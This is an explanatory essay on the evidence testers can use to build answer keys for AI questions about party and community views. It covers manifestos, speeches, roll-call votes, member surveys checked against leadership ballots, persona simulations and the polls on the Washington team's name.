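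Politicians who do reply to surveys may answer inaccurately. In 2014, 112 members of Switzerland's federal parliament answered a survey about their own work. A third said they had asked several times in the previous four years for a government policy to be evaluated, but parliamentary records showed this for only 13.4%. The records came from a keyword search, which may have missed some requests. Members who skipped the survey had made such requests about as often as those who took part, so the distortion came mostly from inaccurate answers rather than from who responded. Opinions are harder to check, because no record shows what a politician really thinks of a policy such as rent caps. Surveys of politicians also can't substitute for the views of a party's supporters, which politicians often misjudge.

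### Speeches, press releases and posts

Researchers can code speeches by hand, as they do manifestos, but they often let a computer compare how frequently each politician uses each word. One common method, Wordfish, treats the expected number of times that speaker *i* uses word *j* as:

Expected count = exp(*aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *cⱼ* · *xᵢ*)

Here *aᵢ* reflects how much the speaker talks, *bⱼ* how common the word is, *cⱼ* how strongly the word is associated with one side, and *xᵢ* the speaker's position. If "phase-out" has a *c* of −0.5, a speaker at −1 will use it about 2.7 times as often as an equally talkative speaker at +1. The program estimates all four quantities from the word counts alone. Researchers then have to check that the scale runs between two policies rather than, say, between technical and plain language. They can average the speakers' positions to get the party's position.

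Schwarz, Traber and Benoit (2015), in *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences*, used this method to compare speeches with votes in a Swiss debate on nuclear power in 2002 and 2003. They analysed 66 votes, and 275 speeches by 30 legislators from six parties. Positions from the two sources correlated at 0.94, mainly because both separated the opponents of nuclear power from its supporters. But members of the Social Democrats and of the Greens, who voted almost identically to others in their own party, differed much more in their speeches. In the parties of the centre and right, where members voted against their party more often, votes and speeches gave similar results.

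The differences among left-wing speakers partly followed opinion in their home cantons. Support for a nuclear phase-out in a referendum shortly afterwards ranged from 23% in Aargau to 52% in Basel-Stadt. In the researchers' model, that gap corresponded to a difference of about 0.46 points between speakers with the same party and voting record, on a scale from roughly −1 to 1.5. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that legislators vote with their parties but aim their speeches at their constituents.

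The speeches were not necessarily more sincere, since a legislator who adapts a speech to local voters is also under pressure, though of a different kind. The researchers doubt that any left-wing members secretly liked nuclear power. They suggest that some borrowed the other side's technical and economic vocabulary while arguing against that side. If an answer key recorded only whether the Social Democrats opposed nuclear power, speeches and votes would give the same answer.

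Debate in Switzerland is also unusually open. Any member who proposes an amendment gets five minutes to defend it, and the researchers found no sign that parties kept dissenters from speaking. Elsewhere, party leaders can keep likely dissenters off the floor, as Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin found in Britain and Germany, so a party's speeches can make it look more united than it is. Leaders have less control over press releases and social media posts. But the writers choose both the topic and the audience, so a tester will find many posts on popular causes and few on awkward ones.

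### Roll-call votes

The easiest way to get a party's position from its votes is to take the majority of its members on each proposal. Researchers who want a left–right position instead estimate one from many votes at once. A common model gives the probability that a legislator votes yes as:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is the legislator's position, *b* is the position at which a legislator is equally likely to vote yes or no, and *a* is how sharply the vote divides the two sides. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a legislator at +1 votes yes 88% of the time and one at −1 votes yes 12% of the time. The party's position is again an average.

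The model rests on the assumption that people who vote together want similar things. In 2024 the Left, the Greens and the far-right Identity and Democracy group in the European Parliament all voted against new rules on national budgets, while the groups between them on the left-right spectrum voted in favour. An answer key based on this vote would have the same entry for all three groups, though they presumably had quite different objections.

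Most parliaments also leave some votes unrecorded, often for strategic reasons, and leaders influence which proposals come to a vote. A politician's voting record can therefore change because the agenda changed, even if the politician's views did not. DW-NOMINATE, the standard set of scores based on votes in the US Congress, shows the parties moving apart over recent decades. About half of that movement comes from sitting members whose scores became more extreme. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, held the agenda constant by using a public questionnaire that put largely the same questions to candidates from 1996 to 2008. They found no evidence that sitting members had moved. The parties had grown apart, mostly on social issues, because more extreme newcomers, nearly all of them Republicans, had replaced moderates. Their data cover only about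 28% of House members, those who completed the questionnaire at least twice, but the voting scores of those members diverged at the same rate as everyone else's.

Party discipline is the best-known distortion in voting records, since it can lead legislators to vote for bills they dislike. This distorts an answer key meant to record individual legislators' views, but not necessarily one meant to record the party's, because on List and Pettit's theory a disciplined vote may count as the party's view.

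### Members of the same party

The political scientists Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw tested in 2017 whether different records put the same US candidates in the same place. They compared six measures of ideology, based on:

- candidates' answers to a public questionnaire
- their votes in state legislatures
- their Twitter followers
- their campaign donors
- placements by survey respondents
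- placements by experts

The measures typically assigned over 95% of candidates to the correct party, but they agreed much less within a party. The average correlation between two measures was 0.57 among Democrats and 0.42 among Republicans, so one measure accounted for only about 33% and 18% of the variation in another.

The measures also predicted votes in Congress poorly. None accounted for more than 60% of the variation in voting scores among Democrats, or more than about a third among Republicans. For candidates who had never sat in Congress, none accounted for more than about a third in either party. Votes in a state legislature best predicted how these newcomers would later vote, but few candidates had cast any.

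In 2010, a measure based on votes placed the Republican Dave Reichert among the most liberal members of his party, while one based on his donors placed him on its conservative wing. An AI that described him as a moderate would have been right by the first measure and wrong by the second. Tausanovitch and Warshaw suggest that such gaps may arise because the measures capture different things, or because they capture the same thing with a lot of error. Low correlations between the measures aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

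Party averages also depended on the data source. Republicans accounted for nearly all of the growing gap between the parties from 1980 to 2012 when measured by voting scores, but Democrats accounted for most of it when measured by donor scores. A tester who asked an AI which party had become more extreme would get opposite answer keys from the two sources.

### Deeds against words

The best argument for basing the answer key on votes is that a yes vote can change the law and voters can hold a legislator to it, whereas a promise is easy to make and a speech can avoid the question. A party also has to take a side, or openly abstain, on thousands of proposals that no questionnaire editor selected. If a party promised rent caps at every election and voted them down every time, most people would consider its votes better evidence of its position.

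*The Strength of Promissory Representation* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009) compared 34 votes in the Swiss lower house with legislators' earlier answers to corresponding questions in smartvote, a voting advice application that candidates fill in individually. The votes matched the answers about 85% of the time. Legislators were more likely to depart from their answers if they were new members, if the public couldn't trace votes to individuals, or if the issue wasn't central to their party. The most important factor was whether the candidate's answer had differed from the party majority's position. Votes are therefore a better guide to the party line than to what individual politicians told voters.

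But the party line may itself reflect a coalition deal, in which a party votes for its partners' policies in return for their support. Earlier research summarised in the same paper found that single-party governments kept over 80% of their election pledges, while coalitions and governments that shared power with other institutions kept around 70%. In 2006, Germany's vice-chancellor Franz Müntefering complained that it was unfair to judge a coalition by what its parties had said in the campaign.

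Opposition parties bargain too. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Greens in the Swiss parliament of 2015 to 2019 often voted closer to the centre to strengthen alliances there. An answer key based on those votes would place the Greens nearer the centre than their reputation suggests. It would correctly describe how they voted, but probably not what they would do with a majority of their own.

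Parties bargain over votes, so a vote can be poor evidence of what a party wants, though it still answers questions about what the party did. Bargaining affects some votes more than others. A coalition agreement usually covers the budget, for example, but may leave members free to vote as they choose on assisted dying. A tester who wants to use votes as evidence of a party's views should look for proposals on which the party wasn't bound by a deal.

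### Thousands of motions

PoliBias, the largest of the AI tests based on votes, comes from *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026). It uses 2,701 motions from the Netherlands with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 from Norway with nine parties, and 2,480 from Spain with ten. It includes only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for that action. A party's vote in favour counts as 1, a vote against as −1 and, in Spain, an abstention as 0.

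Even a key made from official records needed some judgement. Two Dutch parties, GroenLinks and the PvdA, merged during the period, and the researchers entered 0 wherever the two had voted differently. The party NSC didn't exist for part of the period, so they used the earlier votes of its founder, Pieter Omtzigt. An AI that correctly said NSC had no position in 2022 would contradict this key.

Like the main test in GermanPartiesQA, PoliBias tests for the models' own leanings. The prompt told each model to vote for or against the motion, without asking how any party had voted. The models, all small or several generations old, agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones.

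Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the economic and cultural scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. They used partial least squares regression, which works in three steps:

1. It finds weighted combinations of votes that vary as closely as possible with the experts' scores for the parties.
2. It uses those combinations to predict each party's expert scores.
3. It applies the same weights to a model's votes, as if the model were another party.

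In tests that left out one party at a time, the method recovered 81% to 97% of the variation in the experts' scores. Parties' votes are evidently closely related to where experts place them, though the experts may have had those votes in mind.

The models' own positions are harder to interpret. In the Netherlands they landed between about 4 and 6 on both scales, which the researchers describe as centre-left on economics. But a model that voted at random would probably also land near the middle, since its votes would follow no party's pattern. Agreement with particular parties is hard to interpret too, because a model that votes for almost every motion will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. A tester should therefore report how often each model voted in favour.

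A researcher who wanted PoliBias to test knowledge would have to name a party in the prompt and ask the model how that party voted. Chen and colleagues did name parties in a further experiment, but as the supposed sponsors of the motions. Several models, especially GPT-4o mini, then became less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties.

### Simulating the European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested whether language models could predict how members voted. They told the models to act as each of 710 members and vote for, vote against or abstain on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompt included the member's name, age, country, national party and European group, among other details. It also included speeches on the proposal by the groups' representatives, with names and affiliations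 removed. According to its developer, the main model's training data ended before the first vote, so the model should have had to predict the results rather than recall them.

The researchers scored predictions of 27,770 individual votes using a weighted F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For each voting option, the score combines the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it found. The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.793. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always predicted "for" would have scored 0.666.

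The results for each group look very different beside that baseline:

| Group | Llama 3 | Always "for" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.015 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 | −0.001 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.768 | 0.099 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.521 | 0.190 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.309 |
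| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 | 0.394 |

Kreutner and colleagues report that the model scored highest on centre-left and progressive groups, but the top two scores came from groups that supported nearly everything, where the model barely improved on the baseline. It improved most on the far right, though it was still often wrong there. High baselines, which leave less room for improvement, only partly explain this difference, since the model closed 46% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for Identity and Democracy, compared with 16% for the Socialists and Democrats.

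The simulation also predicted a group's majority position correctly in 86.32% of cases, but it never predicted that a group would abstain. The researchers suggest that it missed abstentions partly because it left out coalition strategy. Most abstentions came from groups that were usually in opposition, which can abstain without losing control of legislation.

Some of the model's success came from the speeches in the prompt. A much simpler program scored 0.762 by judging whether each group's representative sounded favourable and giving the whole group that vote, though it had the advantage of being told which group each speaker belonged to. When the researchers replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite, Llama 3's score fell from 0.772 to 0.753 (in a version without written reasoning). Its predictions changed for members on the far left and far right but hardly at all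 for centrists. If the model had contained reliable information about what the far-left and far-right groups wanted, the invented speeches should have had less effect on those predictions.

### What a correct prediction shows

A model can predict a vote correctly from the party's view, from who is in the coalition, or from the fact that most proposals pass. Suppose a governing party favours rent caps but has promised its coalition partner to vote against them. A model that uses only the party's view will wrongly predict a vote for the caps, while one with no information about housing will be right if it assumes that governing parties vote with the government.

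Knowing a legislator's party may also be enough for a good score. Yuan and colleagues asked models to place 225 Swiss legislators on a ten-point scale based on 1,000 votes. The best version, which could consult a database about each legislator, was off by 0.58 points on average. Giving every legislator their party's average score was off by only 0.30. This baseline had an unfair advantage because the averages came from the answer key, but it shows how little of the task depends on knowing about individual legislators. The models also tended to place the Greens further left than their votes, in line with the party's reputation.

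A correct prediction is better evidence that an AI knows a party's view when the tester can rule out easier explanations. The tester can choose votes on which the party broke with its usual allies, and compare the AI with a program that always predicts the party's most common vote. It also helps to ask separately whether the party supports each proposal and how it voted. An AI that answered "supports it" and "voted against" for the Harbour Party would then get credit for both answers.

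## Surveys of party members and supporters

Politicians' speeches and votes show what a small number of people do in public, while a survey can collect the private views of thousands of a party's members or voters, including on issues that parliament has never debated. On the summative account of group belief, their answers are the party's view. The democratic argument for surveying members is that they pay fees, help to pick candidates and in many parties elect the leader, so a policy most of them reject has a weak claim to be the party's own. A survey also shows how divided a party is, which manifesto writers usually prefer to hide.

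Majority views on separate questions can still contradict one another, as they did in the three-member party. The more immediate problem is deciding whom to survey.

### Whose answers count

Wincławska and Pacześniak (2024), in *Party Membership Research*, distinguish formal members from activists and supporters by members' obligations, such as paying a fee, and privileges, such as a greater say in party decisions. Activists canvass and run local branches. Voters are people who chose the party at an election, perhaps reluctantly. Identifiers are people who say in a survey that they think of themselves as, for example, Republicans. The main American parties have no European-style fee-paying membership, so researchers there mostly survey identifiers or registered voters.

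The choice of whom to survey can matter even among people with a formal role in a party. When Jeremy Corbyn defended the Labour leadership in 2016, three groups could vote, and YouGov (2016) polled all of them. Corbyn had the support of 52% of full members, 54% of trade union affiliates and 70% of registered supporters, who had paid £25 to take part. All three groups preferred Corbyn, but an 18-point gap could easily put full members and registered supporters on opposite sides of a closer question.

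Members can also differ from the party's voters. Queen Mary University of London's *Survey of Britain's party members reveals glaring contrasts* covers more than 4,117 members of four parties, surveyed after the 2017 general election. Tim Bale, one of the researchers, warned that members don't necessarily look or think like the people who vote for their party. A tester should therefore name the group in the prompt, as in "What do most Labour members think?" or "What do most Labour voters think?", because the answers can differ and "What does Labour think?" doesn't specify which group is meant.

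### Finding the members

Parties don't publish their membership lists, so researchers either ask a party for help or look for its members elsewhere. With the list, they can draw a random sample in which every member has a known chance of selection. But the party can refuse, many members won't reply, and lists go out of date. *Party membership*, a 2017 article on the Liberal Democrats, reports that the party had around 45,000 members after its defeat in 2015 and 60,000 after Nick Clegg's resignation speech. A list from before the speech would have missed a quarter of the 60,000.

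The first researchers to study Liberal Democrat members used postal surveys with the party's cooperation, while the 2015 survey used YouGov's online panel. *Party Members Project Survey, 2019* (Bale and Webb, 2021) describes how the panel works. About a million volunteers answer YouGov's questionnaires for a small reward, and YouGov asks them which large organisations they belong to. It invited more than 9,000 party members on the panel to take part, and 6,823 did.

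The response rate was over 70%, but only among people who had already joined the panel. Members who never fill in online surveys could not have been selected. The method also relies on people's word that they are members, and some may have let their membership lapse.

Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose 65% of a sample of Labour members had voted for Lucy Powell in the 2025 deputy leadership election, in which she won 54.3% of the vote. The pollster would count each of her voters as 0.84 of a person and each of her opponent's voters as 1.31. Bale and Webb did not weight their data, because there are no official figures for the make-up of each party's membership.

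Surveying readers of websites for party activists is cheaper. *Poll reveals voting intentions of Labour members for NEC election* (Green, 2026) reports a survey of 812 readers of the website LabourList who said they were Labour members. The polling company Survation ran the survey and weighted the answers by age, sex, region and votes in two earlier contests. ConservativeHome, a similar Conservative website, surveys a panel of volunteers without weighting their answers. Weighting by age and past votes can't remove every difference between readers and other members, since someone who reads party news every day is probably more engaged than a member of the same age who voted the same way.

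### Polls beside real ballots

Leadership elections provide a rare check on these surveys, because the party later counts the members' votes. The table compares surveys taken late in six British contests with the results. Each figure is the winner's share, excluding undecided respondents.

| Contest | Winner | Pollsters' panels | Website readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour leader, 2016 | Corbyn | 62% | – | 62% |
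| Conservative leader, 2019 | Johnson | 74% | 73% | 66% |
| Labour leader, 2020 (first preferences) | Starmer | 53% | 45% | 56% |
| Conservative leader, 2022 | Truss | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| Conservative leader, 2024 | Badenoch | 52% | 64% | 56.5% |
| Labour deputy leader, 2025 | Powell | 56% | 57.5% | 54.3% |

The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from The Week in Polls' *How accurate are the ConservativeHome leadership election surveys?* (2024), and those for 2025 from its *How do the polls stack up against actual election results?* (2025). For 2020, Greenwood-Hau compares YouGov's poll with the result, and LabourList's *Members expect Starmer to shift party to centre, poll shows* (2020) gives the readers' answers. For 2024, YouGov's poll comes from The Independent, which reported it about a month before the result, and the result comes from House of Commons Library researchers. The readers'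 figure for that year is recalculated from ConservativeHome's *Badenoch maintains her lead in our final leadership survey* (2024), which had Kemi Badenoch ahead by 55% to 31%.

Every survey in the table put the eventual winner first. In the five contests covered by both panels and readers' surveys, the panels missed the winner's share by an average of 4.8 points and the readers' surveys by 7.9. Surveys taken earlier in a contest did worse, and two had the eventual loser ahead. PoliticsHome's *Labour leadership race wide open as poll puts Rebecca Long-Bailey ahead* reported a LabourList survey in which Long-Bailey led Keir Starmer by 42% to 37%. A JL Partners poll in August 2024 had Robert Jenrick narrowly ahead of Badenoch.

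Chance doesn't explain the largest errors. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a figure of 74% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, but the 2019 poll was off by 8. ConservativeHome ran three surveys that July and found no late swing to Jeremy Hunt, Johnson's opponent, so it's unlikely that members changing their minds before voting caused the error. The panel and the readers probably differed from the members who voted. Both kinds of survey erred in the same direction in 2019 and 2022, so averaging them would not have solved the problem.

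Bale and Webb are confident in YouGov's unweighted member surveys because earlier ones had come within 1% of leadership results. The 2016 contest supports their view, since YouGov matched the overall result exactly and a separate poll of full members, taken after voting closed, matched those members' 59–41 split. The 2019 Conservative poll was much less accurate, but it may not belong to the series Bale and Webb had in mind, because ConservativeHome describes YouGov's polls of that party's members as weighted.

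A ballot also records only the preferences of people who vote. In 2024, about 72% of eligible Conservatives voted (just over 95,000 of 132,000). Turnout in Labour's 2025 deputy leadership election was under 20%, yet 68% of respondents to a Find Out Now poll said they had voted. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the electorate included affiliated supporters whom the polls left out, but the sample probably contained far too many voters. That may have helped Find Out Now predict the result, but it would be a defect in an answer key meant to represent all members.

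Members have usually thought more about who should lead the party than about a particular policy, and polls seem to be less accurate on choices that get less attention. In Labour's 2020 deputy leadership contest, 25% of YouGov's respondents were undecided, compared with 12% for the leadership, and the poll overestimated Angela Rayner's first-round vote by 5 points. In July 2026, Green reported that all the candidates from Mainstream, a Labour faction, looked set to win seats on the party's national executive committee. The Labour Party's *NEC Results 2026* (2026) lists Cat Arnold, who had polled at 6% of first preferences, among the winners, but not Jovan Owusu-Nepaul, who had polled at 10%. Labour's leadership contest that summer added no new evidence because Andy Burnham was the only candidate (Institute for Government, *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?*).

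Members rarely vote on a single policy, so nobody can check most survey questions this way. The errors in the table are large enough to cast doubt on a narrow majority. For instance, the survey in which 55% of the Harbour Party's members opposed rent caps shouldn't make a tester confident that most members do.

### Whether activists are the most extreme

In 1973 the political scientist John D. May proposed a "special law of curvilinear disparity", which holds that a party's activists are more extreme than either its top leaders or its voters. Leaders want to win elections, so they have to appeal to moderate voters. Activists work for little or no pay, so the party has to attract them with its ideas, and people with strong views are the most likely to volunteer. If May was right, a survey of activists would place the party further from the centre than its leaders or voters are.

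Researchers have mostly failed to find this pattern. In 1995 Pippa Norris compared leaders, local officers, members and voters in British parties and found little support for it. In a broader test published in 2017, Joop van Holsteyn, Josje den Ridder and Ruud Koole compared the voters, members and members of parliament of Dutch parties. They looked at average positions on issues and on the left–right scale, and at how opinions were distributed within each group. On average, the members of parliament were the most radical.

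Springer, in *Fixing May's Law?*, describes a similar pattern across the research. Voters are typically more moderate than active members, as May expected, but elected politicians rarely are. Springer argues that this result is partly due to how researchers measure these groups. A survey of all members, for instance, combines branch officers with people who only pay the fee, so it could hide a radical group in the party's middle ranks.

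In *The Death of May's Law* (2022), Wager, Bale and colleagues compared British members of parliament, party members and voters on economic and cultural issues. Conservative politicians were well to the right of their voters on the economy, and Labour politicians were more socially liberal than theirs. Politicians also differed from party members, but by much less. For these two parties, surveying members might therefore be a reasonable substitute for surveying politicians, but surveying voters would give a noticeably different answer key.

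Averages can also hide disagreement among members. In *Emancipated party members*, Kölln and Polk (2017) found in a survey of more than 10,000 members of seven Swedish parties that around two-thirds did not perfectly match their own party on the left–right scale. Even the smallest difference counts as a mismatch, so this figure does not by itself show widespread dissent. The comparison also depends on where members think the party stands, so two people with identical opinions could get different results if one of them misjudged the party. In *A Break in the Representative Chain*, Kölln and Polk (2019) deal with this by combining surveys of members in Denmark, Norway and Sweden with candidates' own answers.

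### Politicians' guesses about public opinion

Politicians can misjudge what voters want even though their jobs depend on knowing, so asking them about their supporters may not replace surveying those supporters. In 2012 and 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked a total of 3,765 state-level politicians in the United States to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues. Compared with estimates based on voters' own answers, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans made the larger errors.

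American politicians might have misjudged their districts because they hear mostly from unrepresentative constituents. In 2023 Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues reported that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland made similar mistakes and were often wrong about which side had majority support. The politicians estimated public opinion no better than ordinary citizens did, and they also misjudged their own party's voters.

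Given these findings, testers can't rely on politicians' estimates to build an answer key based on supporters' views. Testers also have reason to check where an AI's answer comes from, because a chatbot may accurately repeat a minister's claim that "our voters want this" and still be wrong about the voters.

### Answers that change

A survey can reach the right people and still record answers they would not give again. Philip Converse showed this in 1964 with data from Americans who had answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random.

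Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and answered more or less arbitrarily. If some people never changed their answers and everyone else tossed a coin, 30% with firm opinions would be enough to produce the 13 in 20. But the same figure could arise if everyone had a stable opinion and sometimes gave the wrong answer, perhaps because the question was vague. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, two answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

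Share of matching answers = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

For 65% to match, *e* must be about 0.23. Such errors partly cancel out across a group, but they also pull the measured majority towards 50%. If 70% of members truly favour rent caps and each answer has a 23% chance of being wrong, about 61% of the answers will be in favour. An AI that correctly answered "70%" would then appear to be off by 9 points.

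Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder gave strong evidence in 2008 that error explains much of the instability. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's positions became, and with enough questions the positions were almost as stable as party identification. A standard formula shows why. If the reliability of one question is *r*, and *k* similar questions have independent errors, the reliability of their average is:

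Reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.4, averaging the answers to five questions gives a reliability of 0.77, and averaging ten gives 0.87. A tester who wants to know whether a party's members are left-wing on housing should therefore ask several questions about housing. Averaging helps less with an answer key about rent caps alone, because the average describes a general outlook and members can depart from it on a specific policy. Party members are also more interested in politics than the general public, so their answers are probably steadier than the answers Converse studied.

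### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

If people don't always repeat their own answers, it seems unfair to expect an AI to predict every one of them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built this into their scoring in 2024. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The score was:

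Adjusted accuracy = share of answers the AI matched / share the person matched two weeks later

On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the AI matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own when they answered again. The AI therefore got almost a third of the answers wrong. People sometimes describe its result as 85% accuracy, which is the ratio of the first figure to the second.

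The adjustment makes more difference for people who change their answers often. Suppose an AI matches 60% of each of two people's answers, and when asked again, one person repeats 75% of their own answers and the other repeats 95%. The AI scores 0.80 (60/75) for the first and 0.63 (60/95) for the second. If a tester reports only this ratio, a model could look good because it was tested on people with unstable opinions.

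The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose a member has settled opinions on a set of yes-or-no questions but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. By the formula for matching answers, the member's two sets of answers agree 82% of the time. An AI that always gave the settled opinion would match either set 90% of the time, so its ratio would be 90/82, or 1.10. An AI that matched 69% of the time would have a ratio of 0.84 but would reach only 77% of the highest possible match rate. The General Social Survey often offers more than two answers, so these numbers can't be used to correct Park's result, but they show why a ratio close to 1 can leave room for improvement. Reporting both raw percentages beside the ratio is safest.

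### Simulating a party's supporters

Park and colleagues tried to reproduce individuals. Many researchers want to simulate a group instead, and a model can match the group's average while missing the disagreement within it. The invented example below uses a scale from 0 (firmly against rent caps) to 10 (firmly in favour). The last column shows how far the AI's answers would have to move, on average, to reproduce the members' answers.

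| Source of 100 answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Average move needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members: 55 at 2, 45 at 8 | 4.7 | 2.98 | – |
| First AI: 30 at 4, 70 at 5 | 4.7 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| Second AI: 50 at 2, 50 at 8 | 5.0 | 3.00 | 0.3 |

The first AI reproduces the average exactly but describes a party of moderates that doesn't exist. The second describes the party almost correctly, with a small error in the average.

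Scoring one answer at a time can reward an AI for misrepresenting the group. If 55% of members oppose rent caps, an AI that makes every simulated member oppose them will match 55% of individuals. An AI that assigns the two views at random in the correct proportions will match only 50.5% on average (0.55² + 0.45²), although it reproduces the group's split. To reward accuracy about the group, the tester has to compare the distribution of the AI's answers with the distribution of the members' answers.

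Real models have tended to behave like the first AI. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that when ChatGPT answered as Americans of different backgrounds and parties, its average ratings of social groups were close to those in a real survey, but its answers varied less than the real ones. In a 2025 study, Leah von der Heyde and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate voters in the 2017 German election. The model overestimated support for the Greens and the Left, and it predicted the votes of typical party supporters more accurately than those of people with a less common mix of characteristics.

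More information about each person has not fully solved this. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies of "digital twins", simulations built from people's detailed answers to earlier questionnaires. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2 on average, and varied less than the real people's did. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and were more accurate for people with moderate political views. That is a serious weakness in a test of partisans, since many people on a party's wings are not moderates.

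Another 2025 benchmark, SimBench, scores models on how well they predict the full distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets. The best model scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect match. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, who built it, found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when most people agreed but worsened them when opinion was divided. Such training teaches a model to give one good answer, which may be why the model underestimates disagreement.

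Training on survey results can reduce the problem. In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on how answers to 3,362 survey questions were split within different groups of Americans, including supporters of each party. This brought the models' predicted distributions up to 46% closer to the real ones than earlier methods did. All these tests used models older than the flagships of late 2026, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. A tester can check a newer model the same way, by comparing the spread of its simulated answers with the spread in a survey of the same party's supporters.

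## Communities with no official programme

A political party usually knows who its members are and has an office with the authority to answer a questionnaire. Ethnic groups, religious minorities, disabled people and neighbourhoods often have no agreed membership and nobody who can commit all their members to a view. On several theories of group belief, such a community may therefore have no view beyond those of its members. Organisations still speak in its name, and a tester has to decide how far to rely on them.

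People who speak for a community can get its views wrong. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives the example of autism, where relatives and carers may press for medical treatment while autistic people would prefer accommodation and less stigma. An organisation run by members can also be unrepresentative. A residents' association of 40 homeowners might sincerely oppose new flats that most of the area's 2,000 residents would welcome. But its officers may know the details of the plan far better than residents answering a survey about it.

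### Native Americans and the name of a football team

Until July 2020, Washington's American football team was called the Redskins, a word that many dictionaries list as a slur. It is now called the Commanders. The dispute has continued because the team sold merchandise with the old name in August 2026 (Horney and Maske, 2026, *Native American Leaders to Commanders*) and added a spear to its helmet logo in November (Reynolds, 2026, *The Commanders’ embrace of tradition revives a history of racism*). The team says the old name will not return.

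The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Indians Say Name of Washington "Redskins" Is Acceptable* (2004) reports the first of the main polls on the name. Interviewers telephoned 65,047 adults over about a year, and 768 of them said they were Indian or Native American. When asked "do you find that name offensive or doesn't it bother you?", 9% of these 768 said it was offensive and 90% said it didn't bother them. The Washington Post (2016) asked 504 Native Americans the same question by telephone and got the same percentages.

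Stephanie Fryberg, Arianne Eason and colleagues got a very different result in a study published in 2020. They recruited 1,021 people online who identified as Native American and asked them to rate statements about the name and about mascots on a seven-point scale. Woodfork (2020), in *Study: Redskins’ name more offensive than previously reported*, reports that overall 49% were offended, 38% were not bothered and 13% were undecided or indifferent. The table shows this result alongside those for other questions in the 2016 poll and for particular groups in the 2020 study.

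| Question | Who answered | Offended |
|---|---|---|
| Is the team's name offensive? (telephone, 2004 and 2016) | Everyone | 9% |
| Would you be offended if a non-Native person called you this? (telephone, 2016) | Everyone | 17% |
| Is the word disrespectful? (telephone, 2016) | 340 of the 504 | 21% |
| Is the name offensive? (online, 2020 study) | People least engaged in Native culture | 40% |
| Same | Everyone | 49% |
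| Same | People with a tribal affiliation | 52% |
| Same | Young people | 60% |
| Same | People most engaged in Native culture | 67% |

Critics of the 2016 poll mostly attacked its reliance on self-identification. In *On the Shameful and Skewed 'Redskins' Poll*, published in The Nation, the journalist Jacqueline Keeler writes that she has 50 first cousins enrolled in two tribes, none of whom likes the name. In emails with the newspaper, Keeler (2016) argues that many Americans wrongly believe they have Native ancestry, and asks whether the pollsters should have excluded 29% of their respondents.

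Even if 29% of the respondents were not Native American and none of them minded the name, the share offended among the rest would be 9/71, or about 13%, instead of 9%. For that share to reach the 2020 study's 49%, about 82% of the sample would have had to be mistaken or lying about being Native American. The 2020 study also relied on self-identification, so the practice can't by itself explain why the two results differ.

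The Post's polling staff told Keeler that enrolled and unenrolled respondents had given similar answers. In the Mountain states, where 67% of respondents were enrolled in a tribe, only 8% found the name offensive. But the poll reached just 58 people there, so 8% is about five people.

Strength of identification clearly matters, since the 2020 figures rise from 40% to 67% with people's involvement in Native culture. But it can't explain the whole gap between the online and telephone results. If the online sample had included only the least engaged people, the result would still have been around 40%, more than four times the telephone figure.

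Wording accounts for some of the rest. In the 2016 poll, the share objecting more than doubled when interviewers asked about the word instead of the team. Fryberg told Washingtonian, in *A New Study Contradicts a Washington Post Poll* (2020), that people give more agreeable answers on the telephone, and that "offended" is a strong word to use with a stranger when the only other choice is to say you aren't bothered. A seven-point scale lets people object mildly, and the 49% presumably includes some who did. The Post replied that its poll was the most recent to use a random national sample, which is an advantage because people who join online studies may differ from those who don't.

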